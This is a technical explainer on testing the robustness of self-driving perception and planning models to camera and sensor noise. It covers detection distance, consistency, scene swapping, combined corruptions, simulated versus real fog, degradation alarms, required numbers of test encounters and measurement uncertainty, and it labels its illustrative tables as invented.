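The engineer takes clean recordings of a car approaching an object and adds one kind of noise at rising levels. At each level, the engineer notes the distance from which the model detects the object continuously. For a model that outputs only a path, the equivalent is the distance at which the planned speed starts to fall. The engineer also has to count false positives, because a model that detected objects everywhere would also have a long detection distance.

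The distances in this table are invented. As in the Full Self-Driving example, the car starts braking half a second after detection and slows at 7 metres per second squared.

| Noise | Detection distance | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 m | 135 km/h |
| Low | 115 m | 132 km/h |
| Medium | 70 m | 101 km/h |
| High | 25 m | 56 km/h |

This model tolerates low noise, but its performance drops quickly between low and medium noise, so the car's degradation detection has to respond before that point. If the distance stayed the same at every noise level, a detector would probably be tolerating the noise, but a planner might be slowing at the usual place for reasons unrelated to the image.

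In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran a version of this test on NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1, which, like Alpamayo-1.5, generates written explanations of its plans. They added four levels of random noise to the camera images in 1,996 real driving scenes. They measured the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, and how far the noise shifted each planned path.

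| Standard deviation of the noise | Average path error | Paths that moved by more than 5 m in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 m | – |
| 10 | 2.01 m | 18.8% |
| 30 | 2.07 m | 48.5% |
| 50 | 2.16 m | 61.0% |
| 70 | 2.30 m | 70.6% |

The 5 metres is the combined shift of all 64 points on the path, or about 0.6 metres per point. At the lowest noise level, nearly a fifth of the paths shifted by at least this much, yet the average error rose by only a centimetre. Presumably some paths moved closer to the human driver's and others further away. The average error can stay almost constant while individual paths change a lot.

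### Repeating one scene with fresh noise

To measure how random noise affects a model's output, an engineer can make, say, 100 copies of one recording, add different noise of the same strength to each, and count how often the output differs. Filming a still scene with a fixed camera is a similar test with real noise. *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* (2022) describes videos of largely static scenes in which the number of detected objects varied noticeably from frame to frame, although the true number hardly changed.

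Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, propose a measure for this. For two nearly identical images, consistency is

*C* = (*G* − *M*₁ − *M*₂) / *G*,

where *G* is the number of objects present in both images, *M*₁ the number that the detector finds only in the first, and *M*₂ the number that it finds only in the second. If ten pedestrians are in both images and the detector finds one of them only in the first and another only in the second, consistency is 80%. Four common detectors scored between 83.2% and 97.1% on 11 videos, two of them from the KITTI driving data. Frames 0.03 seconds apart also differ slightly in movement and light, so sensor noise probably caused only part of the inconsistency.

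Consistency can distinguish between detectors with the same recall. If a detector has an independent 80% chance of finding each pedestrian in each copy, its results on two copies match for 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the pedestrians on average. If it always finds the same 80% of pedestrians and never the rest, consistency is 100%. Recall is 80% in both cases, but a tracker can often bridge random gaps, whereas it can't help with a pedestrian the detector never finds. A detector that misses everything is also perfectly consistent, so the engineer has to check that the output is correct as well as consistent.

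Models that generate text usually choose their words partly at random, so they can give different outputs for identical data. An engineer can measure this variation first by running the unaltered recording several times. Priyadershi and Frtunikj fixed the random choices in advance, but a tiny change in the image can still make the model choose a different word and then a different path. Their results therefore do not show how much of the movement at low noise comes from the model's randomness.

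### Swapping the scene

The simplest test of whether a model uses a camera is to blank the image, as DriveBench did. But a black image is unusual, and the model may react to that rather than to the missing content. Swapping in another ordinary scene avoids this problem. For example, an engineer can keep the car's speed and route the same, replace an empty road with one blocked by a stopped lorry, and count how often the output changes as it should. With a fusion model, the engineer swaps the data from all sensors together, then from one at a time to find out which sensor the model follows when they disagree.

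The engineer can also remove a sensor gradually. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) narrows the lidar's field of view from 360 degrees to zero and tracks how a modified BEVFusion changes the weights of its internal branches. Unlike removing the whole lidar at once, this can show how early a fusion model starts to compensate. As more regions around objects lost their lidar points, the modified model's lead over the original grew from 3.9 to 8.9 points of mAP.

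Adding fresh noise to the images and also swapping the scene shows whether a model tolerates, is misled by or disregards its sensors. In a hypothetical test, an engineer shows a planner a road with a lorry and an empty road, first in clean images and then in 100 noisy copies of each.

| Behaviour | Clean images | Noisy copies with the lorry | Noisy copies of the empty road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerates noise | brakes only for the lorry | brakes in 98 | brakes in 1 |
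| Is misled by noise | brakes only for the lorry | brakes in 55 | brakes in 12 |
| Disregards the camera | brakes for neither | brakes in 0 | brakes in 0 |

The engineer needs the clean images to tell the two faults apart, because a badly misled model might brake in none of the noisy copies, just like a model that disregards the camera. The two faults need different remedies. Better image data or training on noisy examples may help the misled model, but a model that disregards the camera first has to learn to use it. The engineer also has to test steering and braking separately, since Alpamayo-1.5 relied on its cameras much more for steering than for speed.

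### Combining noise sources

The Warwick researchers' 30 camera noise factors form 435 pairs. With five severities of each factor, every pair has 25 combinations, which makes 10,875 conditions. Priyadershi and Frtunikj needed about 40 hours on one graphics processor for some 18,000 runs, or 8 seconds per run. At that speed, testing every condition on their 1,996 scenes would take about 48,000 hours, or 20 days on 100 processors. A carmaker could run this test once. But combinations of three factors would take 47 times as long, and repeating each condition with fresh noise would multiply the time again, so engineers have to test a sample.

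Testers could shorten the list of factors if some had nearly the same effect as others, but few seem to. *CrowdCC* (2026) compares how simulated corruptions affect models that count people in crowds. Of 253 pairs of corruptions, only one pair, lens flare and haze, had effects that correlated above 0.90, and seven more were between 0.80 and 0.90. Driving models may behave differently.

If none of 300 randomly chosen conditions causes an unacceptable loss, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all conditions do. That could still leave about 100 bad conditions, so the engineer should also test likely combinations, such as low sun with a dirty windscreen.

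For each combination, the engineer compares the joint loss with the sum of the separate losses. Wischow, Gallego and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring and Adapting the Physical State of a Camera for Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how motion blur and sensor noise affect the detector YOLOv4. Its average precision for cars was 26.9 in sharp images with little noise. Slightly more noise lowered it to 18.8, and moderate blur alone lowered it to 24.2. With both, it was 24.7, so adding blur to the noisy images recovered most of the lost precision. BEVFusion, by contrast, lost more than the sum of the separate losses when both its sensors were affected.

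### Comparing simulated with real noise

All of these results depend on how realistic the simulated noise is. To check this for fog, an engineer records a still scene in clear air and again in real fog, and measures the visibility in the fog. The engineer then adds simulated fog of the same density to the clear recording and runs the model on both foggy versions. If the model misses the same objects at the same distances in both, the simulation can replace real fog for that model. If it misses the same number of objects but different ones, the simulated score matches the real one only by coincidence.

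None of the published studies described here has done this for a production car's model, but there are looser comparisons. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested many networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. It compared their scores on photographs with simulated corruptions to their scores on photographs taken in real bad conditions.

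| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation of the networks' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | all conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing models by their average scores. The simulations are less reliable for individual conditions, since simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. The weak result for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter. Some of the overall agreement may arise because better networks score higher on everything. The real and simulated photographs showed similar streets but different scenes, and a correlation does not establish how much performance will fall in real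 fog.

Comparing detectors trained on different data gives a second kind of evidence. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), detectors trained only on simulated fog did slightly worse in real fog than a detector trained only in clear weather. The simulation may have added its own artefacts, for example through errors in estimating the distance to each part of the scene.

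*CrowdCC* adjusts its simulated rain and snow until selected image statistics match those of real photographs, but notes that this does not check whether models rank the same way in simulated and real weather.

### Timing the warning

To test degradation detection, the engineer records when conditions begin to worsen, when the model's performance falls below an agreed limit, and when the alarm goes off. The limit can be the detection distance the car needs to stop at its current speed. From these times, the engineer calculates the warning time, the share of failures without a warning, and the number of false alarms per hour. An alarm is too late if it comes after performance falls below the limit. If performance never falls below the limit, the alarm is false for that model, even if the image is poor.

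Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, comes close to this test. A network estimates the severity *s* of 12 flaws in a camera image, each from 0 to 1, and combines them into a health score:

*H* = (1 − *s*₁)^*w*₁ × (1 − *s*₂)^*w*₂ × … × (1 − *s*₁₂)^*w*₁₂.

The weights *w* are larger for flaws that Aher considers more dangerous. The alarm goes off when *H* falls below 0.8. On images with one simulated flaw at a time, the alarm went off an average of 0.47 severity units before the YOLOv8 detector lost 20% of its clean score. The detector's own confidence gave no advance warning.

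However, the alarm went off under all 12 flaws, although YOLOv8 lost that much under only seven of them. The alarms for the other five, including glare and sensor noise, were false by this measure. The formula makes early alarms likely because, if the network estimates severity correctly, a blocked lens triggers the alarm at a severity of 0.11 and image compression at 0.25, regardless of how well the detector performs.

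The lead is also measured in units of severity, not seconds. For fog it was 0.5, which would be 30 seconds if the fog took a minute to reach its maximum. For motion blur it was 0.1, or a tenth of a second if the blur built up over one second. Aher acknowledges that a proper test would measure visibility, dirt on the lens and detection performance together on the road.

Another approach is to monitor the detector itself, as Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) did in *TRIM*. They trained a network to recognise when the lidar detector CenterPoint had missed an object in the 50 metres ahead, using the detector's internal signals. Of 6,019 test frames from nuScenes, 918 contained such a miss. With the threshold set to catch 95% of these, the monitor also raised an alarm in 75.9% of the other frames, giving about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones in 50 minutes of driving. With the threshold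 set to catch half of the misses, nearly three in four alarms were still false.

Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a supporting signal that cannot work alone as a safeguard. It did slightly better with several frames than with one, and could still predict some misses up to 2.5 seconds ahead, perhaps partly because misses tend to persist. Monitoring the detector's highest confidence was worse than guessing, probably because frames with misses also tend to contain more objects.

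The camera-radar network of Morales and Habibi chose among 11 noise levels from 0% to 100% and was right 54.4% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. It identified the level correctly for 62.2% of camera images but only 20.8% of radar point clouds. This accuracy is a poor guide to the network's value as an alarm, because mistaking 40% noise for 50% counts as much as mistaking 100% for none. A better measure would be how often the network correctly judges whether the noise is above or below the level at which detection fails.

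Wischow and colleagues let the system correct the camera. On a small robot driving through a dimly lit car park, it estimated blur and noise, then shortened the exposure and raised the amplification. Average precision for cars rose from 47.5 to 60.6, compared with 26.1 under the camera's built-in control. The estimate took about 3 seconds on the robot's modest computer, during which a car at 108 km/h would travel 90 metres.

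The laboratory results also show why monitors need testing with several flaws at once. Adding sensor noise raised the average error in estimating one moderate defocus blur from 0.6% to 60%. An extra filtering step partly restored the accuracy.

In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues survey monitors that check a model's input, its internal signals, its output or its agreement with other sensors. They find the evidence too contradictory to say which works best. In one comparison, several methods that had done well in their original papers gave unsatisfactory results. They argue that a monitor should be judged by whether it catches wrong outputs rather than unusual data, because a model can handle unusual data correctly and still make errors on ordinary data.

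An alarm is useful only if the car can respond safely. According to Ferreira and colleagues, handing control to a person is hazardous when the situation requires a fast reaction, and emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. They recommend running the same scenarios with and without the monitor to measure the danger it prevents and the driving time lost because of it. This comparison requires closed-loop testing.

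### How many encounters are enough

If a model misses a proportion *p* of stopped cars in glare, the chance that it misses none in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so after *n* encounters without a miss, the engineer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence, showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters if the model misses no cars, and about 4,700 if it misses one.

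If a car meets a stopped vehicle in strong glare once in 100 hours of driving, collecting 3,000 such encounters would take 300,000 hours, or 150 days for 1,000 cars that each drive two hours a day. A company with a large fleet can do this for a few dangerous conditions, but not for all 10,875, because that would require about 33 million encounters.

The calculation fails if the trials are not independent. Successive frames show the same car in the same light, so a model that misses it once will probably miss it again. If each encounter provides *m* frames whose results correlate by *ρ*, then *n* frames are worth only about

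*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent trials. With ten encounters of 300 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 frames are worth about 20 trials. Without a miss, they show only that the miss rate is below about 15%, not 0.1%.

Published test sets can contain many images but few separate scenes. Morales and Habibi tested their network on 10,086 camera images from a single scene. That number is consistent with 246 photographs in 41 versions each, one clean and 40 showing one of four flaws at one of ten levels. Yatbaz and colleagues tested on 150 scenes and kept all of them out of training, which is much better. The safest method is to count encounters instead of frames and to spread them over different places, days and cars.

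### Carrying measurement uncertainty through the model

Metrologists, who specialise in measurement, want to know how the uncertainty in a sensor's readings affects the final result. In the AutoSens interview *Measuring Trust*, Paola Iacomussi of Italy's national metrology institute objects that simulations and perception systems usually treat sensor data as exact. She proposes that engineers calibrate the sensors, state the uncertainty of their readings, and carry that uncertainty through sensor fusion and the learned model. *Toward Metrological Trustworthiness for Automated and Connected Mobility* (Iacomussi and Schiavi, 2022) had already raised concerns about calibration and data uncertainty.

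Engineers can calculate how an uncertain input affects the output of a simple formula. For a neural network, a practical alternative is to run the model many times on data that vary within the stated uncertainty and measure how much the output varies. This adds to the repeat test the requirement that random noise change in every frame, while a calibration error stays the same throughout a run and changes only between runs. For example, a lidar mounted 0.2 degrees off shifts every object 80 metres away by about 28 centimetres to the same side, and averaging over frames does not remove the error.

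The idea is not entirely new, since Ferreira and colleagues describe a method that carries sensor noise through a network. A small calculated uncertainty can be misleading, because a model that disregards its camera would also produce one. Engineers therefore have to test the model with a different scene as well before they trust the result.

The proposal also needs data that are often missing. EURAMET's *Digital sensor trustworthiness assessment for reliable automotive applications*, a research topic from the association of European metrology institutes, states that information on the uncertainty of car sensors is not fully available and that the effect of this uncertainty on machine learning is not well understood. Iacomussi considers it unrealistic to calibrate millions of sensors individually. She points to statistical calibration, already used for motion sensors, in which tests measure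 how much units of the same type differ. In January 2026, EURAMET held a workshop, *Open consultation on metrology needs for autonomous driving*, on measurement gaps that slow the approval of automated vehicles.

### Cost, secrecy and software updates

Time is a stronger objection to tests in real weather than to tests on recordings. The Sim4CAMSens team needed two winters in Scotland to record 68 hours of snow. It therefore makes sense to search for weaknesses with simulated noise first, then use the scarce real recordings to check the worst ones.

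Secrecy is harder to overcome. An outside tester can drive a car towards a dummy in fog, but swapping the camera image requires access to the car's data connection, which carmakers have commercial reasons to refuse. As a compromise, an independent laboratory could make recordings with the carmaker's own sensors, have the carmaker run the model on them, and publish only the detection distances and warning times. The laboratory would need to supervise the runs and keep the recordings secret beforehand, so that nobody could train the model on them.

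Software updates make test results out of date, sometimes within weeks, but the recordings remain useful. At 8 seconds per run, a new version could go through 3,000 recorded encounters in under seven hours on one processor, and an engineer could then list every object that the old version found and the new one missed. Developers who tune each version on the same encounters will eventually get better results than the model would achieve on new ones, so they need to keep some encounters out of tuning. They also need to store the raw sensor readings, because if an update changes the image processing, images processed by the old version no longer show what the new model would receive.
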